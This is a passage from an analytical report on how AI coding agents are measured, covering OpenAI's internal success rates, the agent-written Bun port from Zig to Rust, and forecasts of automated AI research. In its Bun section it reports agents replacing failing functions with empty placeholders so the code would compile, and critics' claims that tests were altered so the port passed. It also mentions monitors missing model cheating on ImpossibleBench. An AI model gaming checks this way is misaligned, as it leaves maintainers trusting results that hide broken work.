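| Answering technical questions | 72% | iXBT |
| Communication | 69% | TechRadar |
| Analysis | 58% | TechRadar |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | TechRadar |
| Launching training runs | 35% | OpenAI |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% | iXBT |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% | OpenAI |

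Three of the four lowest rates are for building software, the kind of work on which benchmarks make models look strongest.

Because success rates differ so much between tasks, the average can rise without any improvement in the agents. If half of all requests were to monitor training runs and half were to write software for running models, 52% would succeed at the rates in the table. If monitoring grew to four fifths of requests, the average would rise to 68%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase. The average could also understate improvement, because people may hand over harder jobs as they come to trust a tool.

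Success rates also depend on whether they include tasks in which a person helped the agent. OpenAI's first report, from September, counted a task as successful even if a person had stepped in. Over the previous six months, people had done so at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI says the November rates cover tasks that agents completed on their own, and Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the company had updated its method in between. The September and November figures therefore should not be joined into one trend.

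In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A success rate of 35% on tasks of less than a day is consistent with this definition, which allows human direction and sets no success rate. The announcement therefore doesn't imply that the system usually completes such tasks.

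### How a classifier decides what succeeded

Unlike benchmark tasks, ordinary requests don't come with tests or human completion times set in advance. OpenAI therefore uses an agentic classifier, an AI system that can look for evidence before it labels a task, to estimate how long a person would have taken and determine whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by estimated time and calculates the success rate in each group. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

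Records of real use don't always show whether an agent succeeded. Suppose a researcher asks why last night's training run crashed, and the agent blames a full disk. The records contain good evidence of success if somebody then clears the disk and the run finishes, but they may contain none if the researcher just reads the answer and closes the window. Leaving out cases with uncertain outcomes can make the reported success rate too high or too low. With 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 uncertain outcomes, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

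An ambiguous request makes it harder to judge whether the agent succeeded and how long a human would have taken. A researcher might ask an agent to "make the data loading faster", and the agent might change one setting and speed it up by 10%. That is a success if the researcher wanted a quick improvement, but a failure if they wanted loading to take a tenth of the time. The human time is unclear too, because the quick improvement might take a person ten minutes and the larger one three days.

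Mistakes in the time estimates also make the gap in success rates between short and long tasks look smaller than it is. If agents succeed on 70% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, but a quarter of the tasks labelled long are really short, the measured success rate for long tasks will be 40%.

The classifier may also count faulty work as successful. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. A mistake found a week later may leave no trace in the original session. Language models are also imperfect at assessing such records, as ImpossibleBench showed when monitors missed some of the cheating.

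Impossible requests affect estimates most at high success rates. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long, after adjusting the figure upward for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Some adjustment is reasonable, because if one request in ten is impossible, agents must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.8 divided by 0.9).

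OpenAI's published success rates for the two October groups allow a rough check. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the groups, a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through those rates, reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The close match is partly luck, because this calculation makes no adjustment and two points cannot show whether the curve is the right shape. Still, it suggests that the 80% point is in minutes, not hours.

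Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model in the autumn. Naam reads the 80% point on it as about nine minutes, and uses both companies' figures to argue against well-known forecasts. The difference between Google's nine minutes and OpenAI's 16 doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are better, because only OpenAI's figure includes Naam's adjustment and the two companies' staff may ask for quite different things.

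Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) mainly found that some parts of AI research are becoming automated with people still involved, but that the process has not sped up significantly from end to end. The blogger thezvi, in a piece also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, found much of the report frustrating because it gave scores with no way to tell what they meant. According to Naam, Anthropic has not released internal data as detailed as OpenAI's.

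### Signs that do not depend on the classifier

The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at the company's list prices in October, up from $1,500 in September. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, about 11 times as much as in May. iXBT reports that more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

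All of this measures the resources used rather than the results. An agent that tries the same repair six times uses more computing than one that gets it right the first time.

The researchers value the agents. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. These choices were hypothetical, however, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

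The drop in researchers' requests for human help is better evidence. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and OpenAI reports that one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal support channel also fell, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Researchers with broken experiments have good reason to go back to colleagues if the agent's answers don't work, so the drop fits the agent's 72% success rate on technical questions.

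The number of experiments per researcher also rose, reaching a record in August. OpenAI's computing power had grown too, so the agents may explain only part of the increase.

Agents contributed much less to deciding what to try. According to Infobae, pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Some of them said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections, but the researchers were in a position to know, and the pattern is consistent with the poor results on METR's judgment tasks.

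### Half a million lines in eleven days

Outsiders cannot inspect the requests behind a company's success rate. They can read the code of a public project, but they don't know how many similar projects failed.

The most fully documented case is Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, which has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to manage memory themselves. Memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

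Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines, not counting comments, between 3 and 14 May 2026. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Agents then went through every data structure to determine how long each piece of memory had to last.
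2. Agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
3. They translated the rest. One agent wrote each new file, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth made the corrections. At the peak they produced about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet.
4. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, and 64 agents divided them up and fixed them.
5. Agents ran Bun's existing tests and repaired what failed. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

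Sumner merged the result once every test passed on all six platforms. On Linux the suite has more than 60,000 tests, which make about 1.4 million checks. Using the model would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the same job.

The agents needed close supervision. Early on, several of them ran version-control commands that interfered with one another's work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, they replaced the functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner dealt with these problems by changing the instructions rather than the code. One new rule required the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Sumner had also written the original program, so the result doesn't show what an engineer new to the code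 could have achieved.

### After the merge

By early July, Sumner's team knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. The tests had evidently not covered these cases. Most of the bugs came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

For example, programmers often insert an assertion, a command that stops the program if a condition is false. Zig always runs the code that checks the condition. Rust has a version of the command that is left out of the finished program, along with the code that checks the condition. In one place, that code also added a file to a list. The developers' test version still added the file, but the version users got did not, and live updates to some web pages broke.

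Another fault came from a placeholder block size of 64, which an agent had put in with a note to replace it later. The original used up to 2,048. The smaller size cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics also say some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Both claims can be true, because changing a test doesn't mean skipping or deleting it.

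Bun's first stable version in Rust came out on 20 August, according to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026). That was 109 days after the port began, about ten times the eleven days in the headlines. Piirainen, a long-time user, lists a series of missed release dates from 7 July onwards in a complaint titled *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*.

Only part of the delay went to finishing the port, because Bun 1.4 also adds many new features and passes 1,517 more of the tests for Node.js, the older program it aims to replace. Anthropic had already put the Rust version into Claude Code in June. Start-up on Linux became 10% faster, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. Eleven days is a fair measure of how long it took to pass the existing tests, but it leaves out most of the time between then and the release.

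The reported cost is also partial, since Sumner presented the $165,000 as the model cost up to the merge. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that it does not seem to include the computers that ran the tests, and that Anthropic staff and Claude kept working on the code after the merge. If that later work cost $10,000 a day, which is only Lockwood's assumption, the total would have approached $800,000 by late July.

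The speed of a rewrite may matter more than any money it saves. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how a rewrite by hand planned for nine months can take more than two years, because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one must copy. A rewrite finished in eleven days leaves the old program little time to change.

People still disagree about whether the port achieved its purpose. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its checks. Piirainen takes this as a sign that the port did not provide the promised memory safety. Sumner had already written in July that 78% of the blocks were a single line, typically a call into a C library or a pointer from C++ code. Sumner also expected the share of unsafe code to fall.

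The results so far favour Sumner. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes, partly because of repairs the team made after the translation. By Sumner's count, the Rust version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version. Bun's first update after the release resolved another 202 issues, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists 166 more in October. Many of those issues may be older than the port, so the totals do not show how many bugs the port introduced.

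### More pull requests than a project can absorb

Agents kept proposing changes to Bun after the port. On 9 July the project had 1,277 open pull requests from the account its agents use, and by 27 July it had 2,475. Lockwood calculated that running the automatic checks on all of them, one after another, would take 86 days.

By mid-August, Bun had more than 5,000 open pull requests from all contributors, while React, a widely used web library, had 441. Over the previous month, the agents' account had made 15,800 commits (recorded changes) and Sumner had made 790. Piirainen quotes Sumner as writing that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude".

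A backlog like this makes it hard to tell how good the agents' changes are. Suppose agents open 100 pull requests, and maintainers merge 30, reject 10 and leave 60 waiting. The merge rate is 30% if it counts all the pull requests, or 75% if it counts only those decided. The second figure will be too high if maintainers deal with the easy pull requests first. A project with automated review may also merge changes that another project would reject.

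Agents shift the work of the people who run a project from writing changes to choosing among them. This may be why agents raised the number of pull requests much more than the number of releases in Demirer and colleagues' GitHub data.

### Something to check against

Bun was unusually well suited to this kind of rewrite. Its tests are in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could run on both the old and new versions. Sumner also kept the design the same and left improvements for later, so an agent could check what a function should do by reading the original. Models have a similar advantage on MirrorCode.

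Google's largest reported projects are of the same type. StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Argon agents are helping to move the company's C and C++ code to Rust. The projects range from libraries of tens of thousands of lines to Zircon, an operating system kernel of more than 800,000 lines. Google audits all the code automatically and manually and tests it on simulated hardware before putting it into service. The article doesn't give the duration, cost or number of faults, so it is much weaker evidence than the Bun project.

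In another Google project, agents searched performance data from across the company's data centres for ways to save memory, and their changes freed more than 300 tebibytes. The agents had no original to copy, but measurements could show whether each change had worked.

Bun's team has since ported an existing TypeScript checker, and the port passes all of the language's official conformance tests. Dozens of agents can work on such a port at once because the old program defines what the new one should do and a large test suite will often catch an agent's mistakes.

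Agents can fail even when their work can be checked. OpenAI's agents succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs trained models, although engineers can test that software for speed and correct output. Bun's port started from a complete working program in another language, which few ordinary requests include, so its speed is a poor guide to how fast agents could design a program of that size from scratch.

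### Which projects people hear about

Case reports usually come from people whose project worked, whereas a company's success rate at least includes its failures. If twenty teams attempt a large port and one succeeds, the one report that appears will be accurate but will mislead readers about their own chances. Many of these reports also come from companies that sell the model. Lockwood became interested in Bun because a claim supporting a company's large valuation seemed to deserve a careful look.

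The reports also tend to appear when the code first works, before anyone has had to maintain it. In July 2026, Lockwood checked two earlier demonstration projects, a C compiler from Anthropic and a web browser from the coding-tool company Cursor, and found that neither had been changed for months. They may have done all that their makers wanted, but nobody will learn from them how such code holds up under years of repairs and new features. People will learn this from Bun, whose users depend on some 780,000 lines of Rust that agents largely wrote and now largely maintain.

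## Forecasts drawn from coding results

Forecasters have used coding results to predict benchmark scores, the length of tasks that agents will be able to complete, and the date when AI will do research without people. Their predictions of benchmark scores have usually been off by months rather than years. Forecasts of broader capabilities are much less certain, partly because they assume that progress on tasks with automatic tests carries over to work that lacks them. In November 2026 one leading group moved its forecast date for fully automated AI research forward to 2027. It relied heavily on an investigation at Anthropic, and most of the best evidence from that investigation is not public.

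### From a score to a date

Suppose a model completes half of the 16-hour tasks in a test, and a forecaster concludes that AI will automate research within three years. The conclusion needs four steps:

1. From score to ability: the model can also do other 16-hour software jobs, including ones that no program can grade.
2. From ability to trend: earlier models, measured in the same way, lie on a regular curve.
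3. From trend to date: the curve will continue, and the forecaster knows which point on it is high enough.
4. From coding to wider capability: a model at that point can also do the parts of research that are not programming.

Single benchmarks are a poor basis for a long trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that models soon saturate them, and that nobody has yet built benchmarks hard enough for later models. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale of human working time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, as Witkin notes. Second Thoughts concluded that METR's study was of little use for predicting when AI could replace most workers, and that it was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

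### How earlier forecasts turned out

In early 2025, when the best models scored 40 to 52% on SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that the best agents would reach 87% by the beginning of 2026. The top score in February 2026 was 80.9%, and models had passed 87% by June. The forecast was about six points too high, or up to half a year early. That is a good result for a prediction made a year ahead, but it concerns only the score, and by the forecast date OpenAI had found so many flawed tasks in the benchmark that it stopped using it.

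In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI automates coding and then AI research. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, though their median dates were somewhat later. In the scenario, agents scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, a level the best model had still not reached in February 2026. According to Naam, a chart published with the scenario showed that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. METR estimated in November that AI could complete tasks that take people about a week.

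Some of the scenario's other predictions came closer. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written six months after the scenario came out, found that an agent had beaten the score projected for August 2025 on a test of operating a computer, but not until October.

The forecasters later graded their own scenario and arrived at an overall figure of 65%. Second Thoughts objected that this figure mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The forecasters estimated that AI's speedup of research was only 17% of what they had predicted. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction and has since exceeded it, according to a reply from the forecasters' side. The research speedup matters most to the scenario and is much harder to measure than revenue or a test score.

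Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. According to Anthropic's stock market filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The share may have passed 90% earlier, so the prediction could have been roughly right for Anthropic. But Amodei was talking about code in general, and a company that makes a coding model probably uses AI for far more of its code than most companies do.

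Ajeya Cotra of METR at first underestimated how quickly time horizons would grow. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's forecast was higher, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40, because recent growth might be faster than the trend.

In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. In the Planned Obsolescence essay *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

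METR's November figure of about 40 hours is well above the January median and well below the revised guess. That figure is too rough to show exactly how wrong either forecast was, and the year has a few weeks left. Still, Cotra raised her guess more than fourfold largely because of a single, very imprecise estimate.

Anthropic has also predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this a chance of about 6%. It credited the company with making a prediction at all, but called for a more precise definition and earlier milestones that people could check.

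### Extrapolating from 16 hours

In May 2026, METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

With a start of 16 hours, METR's original doubling time of seven months and its latest one of 3.6 months give these results:

| Time after the start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
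|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29 hours | 51 hours |
| 12 months | 52 hours | 161 hours |
| 24 months | 172 hours | 1,625 hours |

METR's estimate roughly six months after the warning was about 40 hours, which lies between the two forecasts for that date and is too imprecise to favour either.

The choice of doubling time matters much more in a long forecast. The two columns differ by a factor of about three after one year and more than nine after two. The horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in 25 months at the faster rate and 49 at the slower one. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon at the start was eight hours, every date would be one doubling time later, which is 3.6 months at the faster rate and seven at the slower one.

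The meaning of a 1,625-hour horizon is also unclear. Cotra argues that few tasks are intrinsically a year long. Several people can't easily share the work of fixing a single bug, because whoever fixes it has to keep the whole problem in mind, but a team can divide a month of work on an online shop into parts such as the checkout page and stock control. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage much larger projects by dividing them among the rest. The horizon, measured by the time one person would need alone, could then rise very suddenly without a similar jump in what a single agent can do.

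Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months.

### Benchmark horizons and work inside companies

Naam argues that these extrapolations start from the wrong place. Naam estimates that the 80% time horizon of agents, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that they complete 80% of the time, is only about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Naam compares these estimates with predictions based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score per model. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with each gain of about five ECI points. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as Naam's estimate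 for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the estimate for Google.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who said that exponential growth on METR's measure, the ECI and other tests suggests very short timelines.

There are several reasons to think the factor of 33 exaggerates the problem. It implies a benchmark horizon of almost nine hours at 80% success, projected from the ECI. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's measurements is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although the two figures are for different models.

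Familiarity with the code also explains part of the gap. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues. If OpenAI recorded the times of its own experienced staff, this alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. Naam acknowledges a difference of up to tenfold. He also acknowledges that the *AI 2027* forecasters had warned of a possible gap between benchmark times and real ones.

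The gap is smaller at 50% success, too. OpenAI's published rates imply that its agents had a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October, and METR's figure of 40 hours is 18 times that. A gap remains, so a forecaster who reads "40 hours" as a week of an OpenAI researcher's ordinary work will greatly overestimate what agents can do alone.

### Why it matters whether the gap grows

If real horizons are always one thirty-third of benchmark horizons, they grow at the same rate but lag by about five doublings, since 33 is about 2⁵. That is a delay of 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or 35 months if they double every seven. A constant gap would therefore move a forecast from 2027 to between 2028 and 2030, but it would not make the event less likely to happen eventually.

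Naam says that the gap is growing, which would be more serious because it reduces the growth rate itself:

1 / (real doubling time) = 1 / (benchmark doubling time) − 1 / (gap's doubling time)

If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and its ratio to the real horizon doubles every year, the real horizon doubles every 5.1 months. After two years, the benchmark horizon has grown about 100-fold and the real horizon about 25-fold. If the ratio also doubled every 3.6 months, the real horizon would not grow.

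Naam's evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The 50% horizon grew faster. METR-style curves drawn through OpenAI's success rates on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks put it at about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It therefore doubled every five months, not far behind METR's 3.6 months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

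These are rough calculations from two points per curve, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. The mix of tasks that researchers give agents may also have changed. Still, the calculations suggest that agents have improved quickly on jobs of several hours while remaining unreliable on short ones. Whether this counts as fast progress depends on whether someone checks the agents' work.

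AI can speed up research even if its horizon at 80% success is short, because people can use it as an assistant and correct its mistakes. METR's investigation at Anthropic concerns this kind of speedup.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Coding output is weak evidence for capability forecasts. In a post about AI that builds itself, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

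METR (2026) worked out how an eightfold increase in code could result from very different effects on researchers' coding speed. In one scenario, code is of little use without other work, such as deciding which experiments to run. AI makes coding at least 23 times as fast, researchers cut their coding time to about a third of what it was, and the time this frees makes them 2.75 times as productive overall. In another scenario, extra code can replace most other work, so researchers nearly double their coding time and need to write only 4.2 times as much code per hour to reach the same eightfold increase.

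METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* later looked for the effect in the models themselves. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR held about 15 interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing use and staff surveys.

Anthropic combines benchmark results into its own version of the ECI. METR estimates that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all the evidence, METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

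The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders have never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published a speedup of 1.7, and newer internal models account for the increase to 1.9. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate.

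METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The acceleration may have other explanations. Naam says that much of the public acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. This does not necessarily contradict METR, because a company can spend more on data, staff and experiments without growing its training compute any faster. METR also notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually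 slow, which would make any later period look fast.

Employees' own productivity estimates don't help much in deciding between these explanations. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

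METR's conclusion is hard to judge mainly because Anthropic, which could remove confidential material from the report, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster. McCandlish also agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and that it's hard to say by how much.

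The finding that the index is rising faster is therefore much better supported than the 80% share. Readers can partly check the faster rise against public benchmark scores, but they have to rely largely on METR's judgment for the 80% share. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and Zvi notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts for the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this level roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar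 work will arrive before 2028.

They reason that if Anthropic's progress has almost doubled in speed and AI causes about 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. That would be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The group then estimated the date of a superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
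| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speedup that comes with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027, if better software alone can keep accelerating progress |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only the simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 (median) |

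Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. It is central to these forecasts because an AI that can program but cannot choose good experiments still needs human researchers. Models did poorly on METR's judgment tasks, and OpenAI's agents played only a small part in deciding what to try. Both findings make a date in 2027 seem somewhat less likely.

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of it, so an error in either would affect many of the dates.

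Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave a less than 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. An event that unlikely is also a reason to suspect the model, and Lifland and colleagues suspect it too. Keeping only the simulated histories that fit the surprise does not fix whatever made those histories so rare in the model. When the group also required the histories to show a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

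AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed by years within months. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at 50%, and by November the whole group expected one in 2027.

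It is sensible to revise a forecast often as new evidence arrives, and the group publishes its mistakes. But these revisions are so large that the next strong piece of evidence could easily move the date by another year or two in either direction.

Zvi, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He argues that much of METR's report should not have surprised people, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar pace.

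### Does "twice as fast" have a meaning?

METR's central result compares the slope of an index in two periods. The comparison measures an acceleration in ability only if a point on the index represents the same gain in ability in 2026 as in 2024. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units in this sense.

A temperature increase from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is the same size as one from 30 to 40. Exam scores don't work this way. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better at it than someone who scores 4, but nobody would call them 50% better. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can usually show which model is better. Problems arise when people use them to say how much better it is, or whether progress is speeding up.

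The ECI tries to solve this with a formula that links a model's capability C to its score on a benchmark of difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. If α is 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%, so those scores imply a gap of three units. That gap depends on Epoch AI's choice of this S-shaped curve. Lewis notes that other curves can fit the scores equally well and would space the models differently.

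Lewis considers that a fairly small problem, because the broad picture would stay the same. A larger problem is that people design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of ability, the index could keep rising steadily while real progress slowed. The formula can detect this only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, which Lewis doubts.

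Time horizons have a natural unit, hours, but an extra hour does not necessarily represent a fixed amount of ability. If it did, the increase from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. The usual solution is to count doublings instead, though Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings are not equally hard either.

Charts of the same models can also look very different because they use different units. At five ECI points per doubling, a model series that gains ten points a year follows a straight line on the ECI chart and quadruples each year on the other.

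Agreement between the two measures is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including the ECI and METR's 50% horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently due to reasoning models. Lewis suggests that a shared measurement quirk could explain the acceleration those two showed in 2024.

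The objection is strong against statements such as "AI is improving twice as fast", and it applies to METR's 1.9 regardless of its confidence interval. It is weaker against a forecast of a particular event. Someone who knew that companies stop needing human programmers at a certain ECI score would only have to predict when a model will reach that score, and the scale's units would not need to be equal. But no company has reached that point, so forecasters have to guess the score.

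### From software to other work

Coding results are more direct evidence for forecasts about AI research, which is partly programming, than for forecasts about other occupations. Marcus suspects that much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic verification, and that such techniques work best in areas like coding. There is no test suite for following the plot of a new two-hour film, to use Marcus's example.

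Some economic models predict that automating AI research would produce years of progress in months. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggested that, if trends held, it might take agents less than a decade to match human researchers on months-long projects.

Surveyed experts mostly give much later dates than the AI Futures Project. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

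The AI Futures Project's milestone is at least as demanding, because it requires AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, yet the group gives it roughly even odds before 2028. Part of the difference may come from timing, because the institute polled its panel in April and May, before METR's report. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody slows development. But these two factors don't fully explain a disagreement of about 20 years. It probably reflects different views of the fourth step, from coding to everything else, for which coding benchmarks offer the least evidence.
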